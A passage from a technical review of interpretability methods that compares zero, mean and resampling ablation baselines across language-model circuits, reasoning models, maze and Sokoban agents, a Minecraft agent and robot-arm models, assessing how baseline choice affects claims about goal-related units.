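The means also came from the same repeated sequences as the test. If head 3 signals that a token has appeared before, its mean could still contain much of that signal, so the result doesn't rule out head 3 as a source of the feature. Using means from similar sequences without a repetition would test this better.

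The researcher limited the claim to one model and one layer. The effect sizes come from a single run, although the broad finding held for SAEs trained from three random starts. The researcher didn't try resampling and couldn't tell whether many heads each contribute a little or several heads can substitute for one another.

Even "set this head to zero" can mean two different things. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a natural way to write the code zeroes part of the attention layer's final output, after the layer has mixed its heads together. This removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. To isolate a head, the researcher has to zero its output before the mixing step.

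### Conclusions that survived a change of baseline

Some results barely depend on the baseline. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a small group of heads reduced its accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised its accuracy at ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, means taken from ordinary sums, or values chosen separately for each problem. The model reverted to ordinary addition, so it's hard to attribute the change to general damage.

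*Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their importance for recalling facts. The first layer's feed-forward block ranked highest under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping values between prompts.

A better test can also be less sensitive to the baseline. When Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by ablating each head once in the intact model, the test's score ranged from 0.603 with a zero baseline to 0.753 with a mean baseline. Their own method also ablates each head after removing the main heads, and it scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four baselines.

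Li and Subramani ran the most extensive check of whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. They studied six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of units with the highest importance scores, and a task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts. They did this first for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, then separately for single neurons, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

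Necessity here is how much more accuracy is lost by ablating the circuit than by ablating a random set of the same size and composition, as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses, in percentage points, when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
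|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both the zero and mean baselines, circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, while circuits made of larger components mostly aren't. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 for the larger components and 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the scoring method. Individual figures varied more between baselines. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the specificity gap for neurons chosen by EAP-IG rose from 19.9 points with zeros to 32.2 with means.

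However, Li and Subramani changed the baseline only when they tested the circuits. They had already found the circuits using scores based on the difference between a unit's activations on a prompt and on an altered version of it. The check therefore can't show whether a search with another baseline would have found the same units. Changing the scoring method did affect which units they found. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23% of their combined heads and blocks, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% on average.

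### When the two tests disagree

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) found that their necessity result held when the baseline changed, but their sufficiency result didn't. They wanted to adapt language models to local languages of Indonesia by retraining only the heads that matter for a task. To find those heads, they had Llama models classify Indonesian sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They then tested the heads on Indonesian and four local languages.

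In the 3-billion-parameter model, the circuit had about 52 of 672 heads. The researchers compared it with three other sets of the same size: heads their method scored as working against the right answer, heads it scored near zero, and random heads from outside the circuit. The figures below are percentages of the full model's accuracy, averaged over the five languages.

| Heads | Accuracy kept, all other heads at their means | Accuracy kept, all other heads at zero | Accuracy lost, these heads at their means | Accuracy lost, these heads at zero |
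|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9 | 64.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| Scored as opposing | 61.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Scored near zero | 62.1 | 69.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Random | 62.2 | 52.0 | 3.1 | −1.8 |

Under mean ablation, the circuit was by far the best set of heads to keep. Under zero ablation, the model performed better with only the supposedly irrelevant heads than with only the circuit. But ablating the circuit reduced performance the most under both baselines, and Nur'aini and colleagues treat this as the more informative result.

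The number of replaced heads may explain much of the difference. The sufficiency test replaces about 620 heads and the necessity test about 52, so zeroing has far more chance to disturb the model in the sufficiency test. The measure is also weak evidence of sufficiency because it doesn't subtract the accuracy a model would keep by giving every sentence the same label.

The comparison somewhat favours means, because Nur'aini and colleagues removed heads from their initial circuit to improve a mixture of these same two scores, both measured with mean ablation. A circuit chosen that way should do better with means than with zeros, so its lead in the necessity test with zeros is more convincing.

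### The case for zero in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* gives a reason to use zero as the baseline even if zero isn't a normal value. The researchers compared circuits from before and after post-training, the further training that turns a general language model into one that reasons step by step. They asked whether the model needs the heads that appear only in the circuits from after post-training.

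They argue that the question is how the model's test scores would change if these heads were removed and contributed nothing. Mean ablation would leave the heads' average contribution in place. They also had trouble finding a suitable reference set, because mathematics problems vary so much in length, meaning and stage of reasoning.

Their early trials with means were discouraging. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they ablated five of the new heads and, separately, five heads that appeared only in the original model's circuit. Each ablation reduced the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. In the main experiments, they zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads:

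| Heads set to zero in the 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| New after post-training | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation separated the groups, but not always in the direction the researchers' account would suggest. The new heads mattered more on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, while the original model's heads mattered more on AMC and on the science questions in GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing either the new heads or the original model's heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

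Mean ablation's failure to separate the groups isn't in itself a reason to reject it, since the two groups may carry similar amounts of information that varies with the problem. The total collapse from zeroing the trivia heads could come from losing either information or the heads' constant output. Setting those heads to their means as well would help distinguish these explanations.

Zeroing a head removes both what it did before post-training and what post-training added. The resulting damage may show that the reasoning model needs the head, but not that the model needs what post-training added. A more natural baseline for testing that might be the same head's output in the original model on the same text.

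### Does the question settle the method?

Some researchers believe that every sufficiently clear question has one correct ablation. They would use zeros to find out what it would take to build the behaviour from scratch. They would resample to find out how the circuit performs on average when the rest of the model carries typical but unrelated activity, and they see mean ablation as only an approximation to that. For the worst case, they would search for the most harmful values.

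Miller and colleagues agree that the ablation partly determines the task. In the naming example, zeros are appropriate if the circuit should include whatever leads GPT-2 to predict a name next. They recommend means over similar prompts if the circuit only has to choose the right name once the context calls for one. But they see no general reason to prefer means to resampling, even though that choice can completely change the result, as it did for the sports circuit.

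An invented version of the sports example shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the logit of the right sport, and the rest of the model adds 3 to the logit of whichever sport its activations come from.

- With means over all three sports, the rest adds 1 to each. The right sport wins by 3 to 1.
- With values from an athlete in another sport, the right sport loses by 2 to 3.
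- Averaging the predicted probabilities over donors from all three sports gives the right sport about 0.50 and each of the others about 0.25, so it wins again.

A researcher could ask whether the circuit can produce the right answer when the rest of the model favors no answer, or whether it can do so even when the rest favors a wrong one. Each question has a suitable ablation. A precise question may well determine the method, but most claims about circuits aren't precise enough to do so. For example, the usual claim that the circuit "recalls the sport" could mean either.

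*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation, even though its researchers consider causal scrubbing a stricter test, because even part of causal scrubbing was much harder for their circuits to pass. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look much better than it is, since unusual activations should harm performance far more often than they help. They also confirmed that ablating the circuit destroys performance. That check is worth keeping because, in the Indonesian results, an ablation harsh enough to hurt most sets of heads made an apparently irrelevant set look better.

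For always-active units, even the question about building a behaviour from scratch can mean more than one thing. In the debate over the naming circuit, one suggestion was that means over general web text should work as well as zeros, because they would also erase the signal that a name comes next. The two baselines are similar for a unit that is near zero on most text. But a unit that stays near 10 on all text would remain near 10 under the web-text mean and drop to 0 under zero ablation. The web-text mean is therefore better for finding the units that signal that a name is due, and zero is better for finding everything a rebuilt model would have to supply, including its constants.

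## Switching off goal-related channels in trained agents

An agent is a network that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a new observation. Most of the agents discussed here were trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. If an agent keeps heading for a particular object, a researcher can look for the units that represent the object, ablate them and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. But an agent in the middle of a task nearly always has a target, so the units that represent it may never be inactive.

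*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner. After training, when the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By inspecting these grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose activations were positive at the cheese's location.

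They tested the 11 channels by resampling. On each of 200 mazes, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

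Both tests insert values from a different maze, so general damage can't easily explain the gap between them. The 40% figure may also understate the channels' influence, because the old and new cheese locations can lie along the same branch and require the same action. The 11% means that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location, or that the inserted values are inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations.

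A second measurement gave a weaker result. On 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every free square:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location matters only for the first set, but matching the location removes less than a third of the effect. Mini and colleagues concede that this is weaker than they would expect if the channels represented only the cheese's position. Most squares probably offer only one sensible way forward, which would weaken any effect averaged over the whole maze.

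### Moving the cheese and removing it

Resampling suits these channels because they work like a map of where the cheese is. Suppose a channel is at 5 on the cheese's square and at 0 on every other square. If the cheese is equally often on each of 100 squares, the channel's mean is 0.05 on all of them, so mean ablation would replace one strong cheese signal with a hundred weak ones. If the means were taken over the training mazes, the weak signals would all be in the top-right corner. An agent that then went to the corner might be responding to those signals rather than following its old habit of going there. Setting the channel to zero would give the agent a map with no cheese, which it never encountered in training.

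A donor maze always supplies a map with one cheese on it. It also lets the researcher make a definite prediction, in the spirit of causal scrubbing, that the agent will behave as if the cheese were where it is in the donor maze. In the examples from Mini and colleagues, the agent went to that location when it was near the corner. When the location was far from the corner, the agent ignored it and headed for the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese that is far away.

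Resampling moves the cheese but doesn't remove it. To remove it, Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at the start, and subtracted the difference from the activations of the whole layer. If $h$ stands for those activations, the edit at the starting square is

$$h_{\text{cheese}} - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}) = h_{\text{no cheese}}$$

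so it gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. At other squares it is an approximation. Across 100 mazes, the edit made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision square. In several mazes the agent behaved as if the cheese had gone, though in a few it did not.

The baseline here is the channels' values when the target is absent and everything else is the same. This baseline is easy to find in a simulated maze, because the researcher can delete the target and run the network again, but it is hard to find for a sentence.

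Even a perfect "off" value for the 11 channels wouldn't remove the goal. Mini and colleagues also tried to attract the agent to chosen squares by raising activations in these channels, and scored each attempt by how probable the steps towards the square became. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695, but putting real cheese on the square scored higher than either. Other parts of the network must therefore also track the cheese.

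### A maze agent whose channels are always in use

The maze-playing network that inspired the invented levels of 4, 8 and 12 is a harder case. Its active channels are the same for every target. A researcher at the University of Cape Town trained it for a master's thesis to play Heist, a game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network has five convolutional layers and plays almost perfectly.

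The researcher placed an object at the end of a T-shaped maze and let the agent walk towards it. At every step, the researcher recorded the network's activations with the object shown as a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem. The cheese agent had dedicated channels, but in this agent the same channels responded to all four objects. The average activations for the four objects rose and fell together during the walk, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one late convolutional layer and 0.931 in the next, but the level differed between objects.

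The first layer is an exception. Five of its channels identify blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, five identify red keys and three identify the gem. From the second layer on, the network combines these signals.

The channels' activations also change during a game as the agent makes progress. In one channel of a late layer, the average activation over the grid rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end, with jumps when the agent collected something. The channel was strongly negative along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and close to zero around objects it had already collected. An activation near zero in this channel therefore seems to indicate that the agent has finished with that part of the maze, rather than that there is no signal.

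To test this, the researcher used a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm and no locks, and zeroed the activations in three of the arms. The agent could walk into any arm, but it went to the remaining one in every trial. When the researcher shuffled the objects between arms, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to steer the agent every time, and omitting certain single channels from those 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

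Setting an unvisited arm to zero works here because zero is close to the value for "done". On the dose scale, the change is nearly a full swap from "to do" to "done", and the neutral midpoint would be about halfway between the two values. The researcher describes the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing objectives whose turn hasn't come. The result supports the first description, because if the negative values suppressed an objective, removing them should have attracted the agent to those arms, but the agent stayed away.

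### Shifting every activation by the same amount

The researcher also added the same number to every activation in a layer. In the cross-shaped maze, the unmodified agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. With 4.8 added to a late layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. The red key came first most often, 52% of the time, when 5.8 was subtracted. The agent could still find its way around, although at extreme offsets it more often failed to collect anything.

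A uniform offset removes no information, as in the earlier example of subtracting 10 from a unit on every input, so the agent must have responded to the change in level. Zeroing an always-active channel might therefore redirect the agent just by shifting the channel's level.

The researcher proposes that higher activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. This fits the positive offset, but lower activations should then resemble the very start, and the explanation doesn't account for why they lead the agent to the red key, which it normally collects last. In an earlier layer, a positive offset of just 0.3 also sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The researcher acknowledges that it is hard to predict which offset leads to which object, and that the offsets may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally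 uses.

The researcher used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to check whether each shared channel was a mixture of separate signals, one for each object. If so, an SAE should have learned separate features for blue keys, green keys and so on. The researcher trained five SAEs on each of two layers. Networks running on the SAEs' reconstructions kept 99.6% and 102% of the original performance, but a single SAE feature, like a channel, could steer the agent to several different objects, depending on its value. However, these SAEs reproduced nearly all the variance in the activations, so training may have put little pressure on them to find a sparser description.

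Most of the steering in that check also needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The researcher regards the clamping test as the stronger causal evidence, because zero is within the normal range. That test shows that the agent relies on marks at particular places, but it doesn't show that different levels stand for different objects. The evidence for that comes from recordings of ordinary activity and from off-distribution edits.

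Even the clamping test creates an unusual combination, because the agent can see a key in an arm while the zeroed channels mark that arm as finished. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one small network, in one game. The researcher saw the same spatial pattern in versions saved at other points in training, but individual channels differed in detail.

### Four baselines for the same channel

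In the published tests on the Heist agent, researchers zeroed parts of channels and shifted whole layers. We can only infer what would happen if they replaced an entire channel. A simplified case makes the differences between baselines easier to see.

Suppose a channel covers the four arms of a cross-shaped maze. It is at −12 in every arm with something left to collect and at 0 in every finished arm. Its average over the grid then rises from −12 to −9, −6 and −3 as the agent collects the three keys, much as in the real channel. The mean over these four stages is −7.5. These are the mean squared changes if the researcher sets the whole channel to zero or to that mean:

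| Collected so far | Activations in the four arms | Change with zero | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −12, −12, −12, −12 | 144 | 20.25 |
| Blue key | 0, −12, −12, −12 | 108 | 29.25 |
| Blue and green keys | 0, 0, −12, −12 | 72 | 38.25 |
| All three keys | 0, 0, 0, −12 | 36 | 47.25 |

At the start of the game, setting the channel to zero changes it about seven times as much as setting it to its mean. By the last stage, setting it to zero changes it less. Two researchers who tested the same channel at different points in the game could therefore disagree about which baseline is the smaller change.

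Setting the channel to zero would mark every arm as finished. Judging by the clamping test, the agent should then stop seeking out any of them, unless other channels still guide it. This would show that the agent relies on the channel, but not that zero had merely removed information, since the agent might also wander because the channel now marked every arm as finished.

Setting the channel to its mean would mark every arm, finished or not, at about 60% of full strength. This removes the differences between arms without making the game look finished, so it is a better test of whether the agent uses those differences. Late in the game, though, it might send the agent back to arms it had already cleared. The mean also depends on how long the agent spends at each stage. If half of the recorded steps came before the first key and the rest were spread evenly over the other stages, the mean would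 be −9.

Resampling the channel from another maze at the same stage would keep its overall level right but could put the marks in the wrong places. After the blue key, for example, the other maze would also have one arm marked as finished, but it would be the correct arm only a quarter of the time. In ordinary mazes, whose corridors differ, many marks would fall on walls. If the agent still behaved normally, the channel's overall level would matter more than the positions of its marks.

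Resampling from another stage of the same maze gives the most specific prediction. The researcher could delete the blue key from the scene, record the channel, and insert the recording into a run with the blue key present. If the channel marks what is left to do, the agent should skip the blue key and go for the green one. Inserting an early recording late in the game should send the agent back to an arm it has already emptied. Going to the predicted wrong place is better evidence than simply failing, because general damage would rarely send the agent there.

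Any of these tests would have to replace all the relevant channels together, because the zeroing results show that at least 13 contribute. The tests may also run into trouble, because the researcher found that steering the agent with differences between activations, as Mini and colleagues did with cheese, was much less precise than using a uniform offset. Replacing activations with recorded ones might work better, since each recording is a state the network has actually been in, but this hasn't been tested.

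### Zero and mean in a Minecraft agent

Early work on agents assumed that zero was the right value for switching off a unit. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained agents on tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, then clamped between 5% and 90% of a layer's units to zero. They reasoned that this stops information from flowing through the units, but clamping them to any constant would do the same. Their units were ReLUs, which at least normally output zero some of the time. Even so, some ablations raised the agent's score. The researchers suggest that the ablated units had been competing with others, but testing another constant would have helped to rule out the possibility that the choice of zero contributed to the higher scores.

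In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues made the most explicit comparison of zero and mean ablation in a single agent. They studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters that was trained on 70,000 hours of human play and then with reinforcement learning. They recorded 300 frames in which the agent runs up to a villager standing under some leaves, apparently mistakes the villager for a tree trunk and starts punching. On each frame, they ablated the 8,192 individual outputs of the agent's attention heads one at a time and measured how the probability of attacking changed. They noticed no large differences between zero and mean ablation, so they used zero ablation for simplicity.

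They give no figures for the comparison, and their design made any difference hard to detect. No single ablation had much effect when the agent was nearly certain to attack or nearly certain not to, so the choice of baseline could make little difference in those cases. The outputs may also have averages near zero, as most activations inside RoBERTa's attention heads do, which would make zero ablation and mean ablation almost the same edit. The result offers some reassurance about single outputs of attention heads, but it has little bearing on a channel that averages −12.6.

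Mean ablation and zero ablation both identify one larger component as influential. Joseph and colleagues had previously replaced whole heads in VPT with their mean outputs and found that one head in the first attention layer strongly affects whether the agent attacks. Jucys and colleagues used zero ablation and found that the most influential outputs in that layer belong to the same head. But replacing the whole head with its mean output did not affect how well the agent completed its task, so a component can influence single actions without being necessary for the final outcome.

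In another test, Jucys and colleagues reset the agent's memory to its starting state at every step. The agent struggled to chop a single log and never crafted anything. The starting state occurs in every game, but only on the first frame. Resetting to it is similar to giving the Heist agent a recording from an earlier stage, because both supply a normal value at the wrong point in the task.

### Clearing a plan from memory

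Researchers have another way to switch off a unit in a network that keeps information from one step to the next. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's hidden state, which is part of its memory, hold planned paths. For example, one of these channels might be active on every square from which the agent plans to push a box to the right.

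To switch off the goal-related channels, the researchers set each channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the current value from the present scene and the other channels. This erased what the channel had stored but let it respond normally to the scene. They chose this method over holding the channels at zero to keep activations closer to those in training.

Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. For an always-active unit in a recurrent network, this kind of edit has the advantage of removing the unit's memory without holding the unit at an unusual value.

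Taufeeque and colleagues also used mean ablation, but to find out which parts of the memory mechanism they could ignore. They replaced entire parts with their means. Replacing the cell state, another part of the memory, reduced performance by 21.28%, and replacing the gate that controls how much of the cell state the network forgets reduced it by 2.66%. When they replaced the whole hidden state, the agent couldn't solve any puzzles. That last result can't be compared with the 57.6%, because the replacement covered all 96 channels and didn't let the network recompute them.

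In this network too, setting a path channel to zero would remove more than the plan. It would also remove the negative activations that appear where a path runs into an obstacle. These spread back along the path and erase it, which lets the agent try another route.

To test the warnings, the researchers made the negative activations positive. The neighbouring part of the plan then survived in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9% for channels that hold short-term plans. This edit both removes the warning and adds support for the path. If the warning causes the plan to be dropped, setting the negative activations to zero should also preserve the plan. Comparing the two edits would show how much of the effect comes from the added support.

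In the Heist agent, negative values mark places to go, whereas in the Sokoban agent they usually mark places where a path fails. In some Sokoban channels, though, negative values mark the plan itself. A researcher therefore has to work out separately for each channel what positive, negative and zero values mean.

### What a robot does after the edit

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied six models that control robot arms, mostly from a camera image and a written instruction. They replaced activations in two ways that give very different kinds of information. In some experiments they set all the activations in a layer to zero. In others they inserted activations recorded during a different episode, a form of resampling.

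One of the models, X-VLA, normally completed 90% to 100% of the tasks in four groups of tests. Zeroing any one of its 24 layers reduced its success to 0%. Inserting activations from a different task also reduced it to 0%, across 3,150 pairs of tasks. The success rate therefore doesn't distinguish the two replacements. However, in 99.8% of the episodes with inserted activations, the arm's path was more like the path for the task the activations came from than the path for its own task. The robot was apparently reaching for where the other task's objects would have been.

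Zeroing a whole layer can break a model simply because a later layer that depends on it receives no information about the scene. Inserted activations still carry information about a scene, so the robot's movements can reveal what they contain. However, they may not match the robot's position, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that this may create invalid internal states. Their main evidence that the edit did more than break the model is the arm's path.

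That evidence varies between models. The arm's path was closer to the donor's task in 99.6% of cases for a model called π0.5, but in only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 (50% would mean no preference). In GR00T's longest tasks the figure was 33.3%, so the arm's path usually stayed closer to its own task.

The experiment that came closest to testing a target used a single scene, with the objects left in place. The researchers gave a robot one instruction while inserting activations recorded under another, and its behaviour followed the inserted activations 93.3% of the time. This resembles a counterfactual pair in a language model because only the instruction differs. Zeroing the same activations could show that the robot's behaviour depends on them, but not which instruction they encode.

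Grant and colleagues also zeroed SAE features associated with concepts such as "bowl" or "cabinet". They tried more than 15,000 combinations of concept and task, and the share with no effect ranged from 28% in one model to 92% in another. They interpret this as a difference in how sensitive the models are. Mean ablation would be a useful second test for any of these features that are nearly always active.

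### Features strengthened by reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ablated features in language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They wanted to know why this training also improved answers in other subjects. To compare each trained model with its base model, they used a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for both. They then selected features that were more active in the trained model on questions that only the trained model answered correctly. This gave 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

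In the trained models, setting these features to zero turned between 14.0% and 46.2% of the selected correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and the test. In the base models, setting the same features to a fixed value of 3.0 corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of the wrong answers. The two experiments used different replacement values in different models, so they don't compare two baselines for the same feature.

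The choice of questions makes both results look stronger. The trained model had answered every question correctly and the base model had answered every one wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. Most of these questions have four or five options, and random guessing would get 20% to 25% of them right. The gain of 55.6% is well above that, but for Qwen2.5-7B, two of the five gains were below 15%. Applying the same edits to an equal number of random features would give a fairer comparison.

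As with the attention heads in reasoning models, setting a feature to its base-model value would be a better test of what training added than setting it to zero. If a feature averages 2.0 in the base model and 2.6 in the trained one, zeroing it removes 2.6, although training added only 0.6. These experiments measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about how an agent pursues a goal, even though the models were trained with reinforcement learning.

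### How much of the evidence is about goals

There is good direct evidence that changing a few internal activations can redirect an agent. The cheese agent, the Heist agent and the robots all went to different places after such edits. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's action in 99.7% of attempts by editing the four channels that hold its next move.

There is much less direct evidence on how the choice of baseline affects such conclusions. For zero versus mean ablation, the evidence is largely Jucys and colleagues' remark that they saw no large difference. The robot experiments provide a more informative comparison of zeroing with inserted activations, but Grant and colleagues didn't design them to compare baselines on the same units. None of the experiments described here measured zero, mean and resample ablation on the same set of goal-related channels.

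The case for caution therefore comes mainly from language-model results on massive activations and circuits. The arithmetic for linear readers also applies to agents, but we can still only extrapolate how much more damage it does to set a real goal-related channel to zero than to its mean, and whether the difference changes what an agent does.

The baseline could also matter more for agents than for language models, because each action affects the next observation and small errors can accumulate. Suppose one ablation makes an agent choose a disastrous action on 0.1% of steps and another does so on 1%. The difference would be hard to see in a test of single actions, but over 100 steps the agent would avoid disaster about 90% of the time under the first ablation and 37% under the second. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, this could determine whether the agent succeeds.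 In a game where mistakes can be undone, the agent might recover under either ablation.

These units also may not represent goals at all. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the effect of the cheese, the agent often behaved as if it couldn't see any cheese. This is different from seeing the cheese but no longer wanting it, though both can lead to the same path through a maze. The Heist agent avoided zeroed arms whatever object they held, so that test was more about places than objects.

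The robot study shows the same difficulty more clearly. In the final layer of one part of π0.5, Grant and colleagues found 20 of 1,024 dimensions that together best distinguished four tasks. When they replaced only these dimensions with values from another task, the robot still completed its original task every time in three of the five task pairs they tested, and 67% of the time in a fourth. They conclude that the model stores the goal separately from the movements. But if these dimensions controlled the robot's goal, replacing them should have changed its behaviour. They may only reflect a choice already made elsewhere in the model.

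*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* describes a failed attempt to find a general goal-seeking ability in a small agent and redirect it toward a different goal. The researcher did find reflexes tied to specific goals and could partly redirect them. If larger agents work the same way, ablating a goal-related unit may disable one such reflex and leave the others intact, regardless of the baseline.
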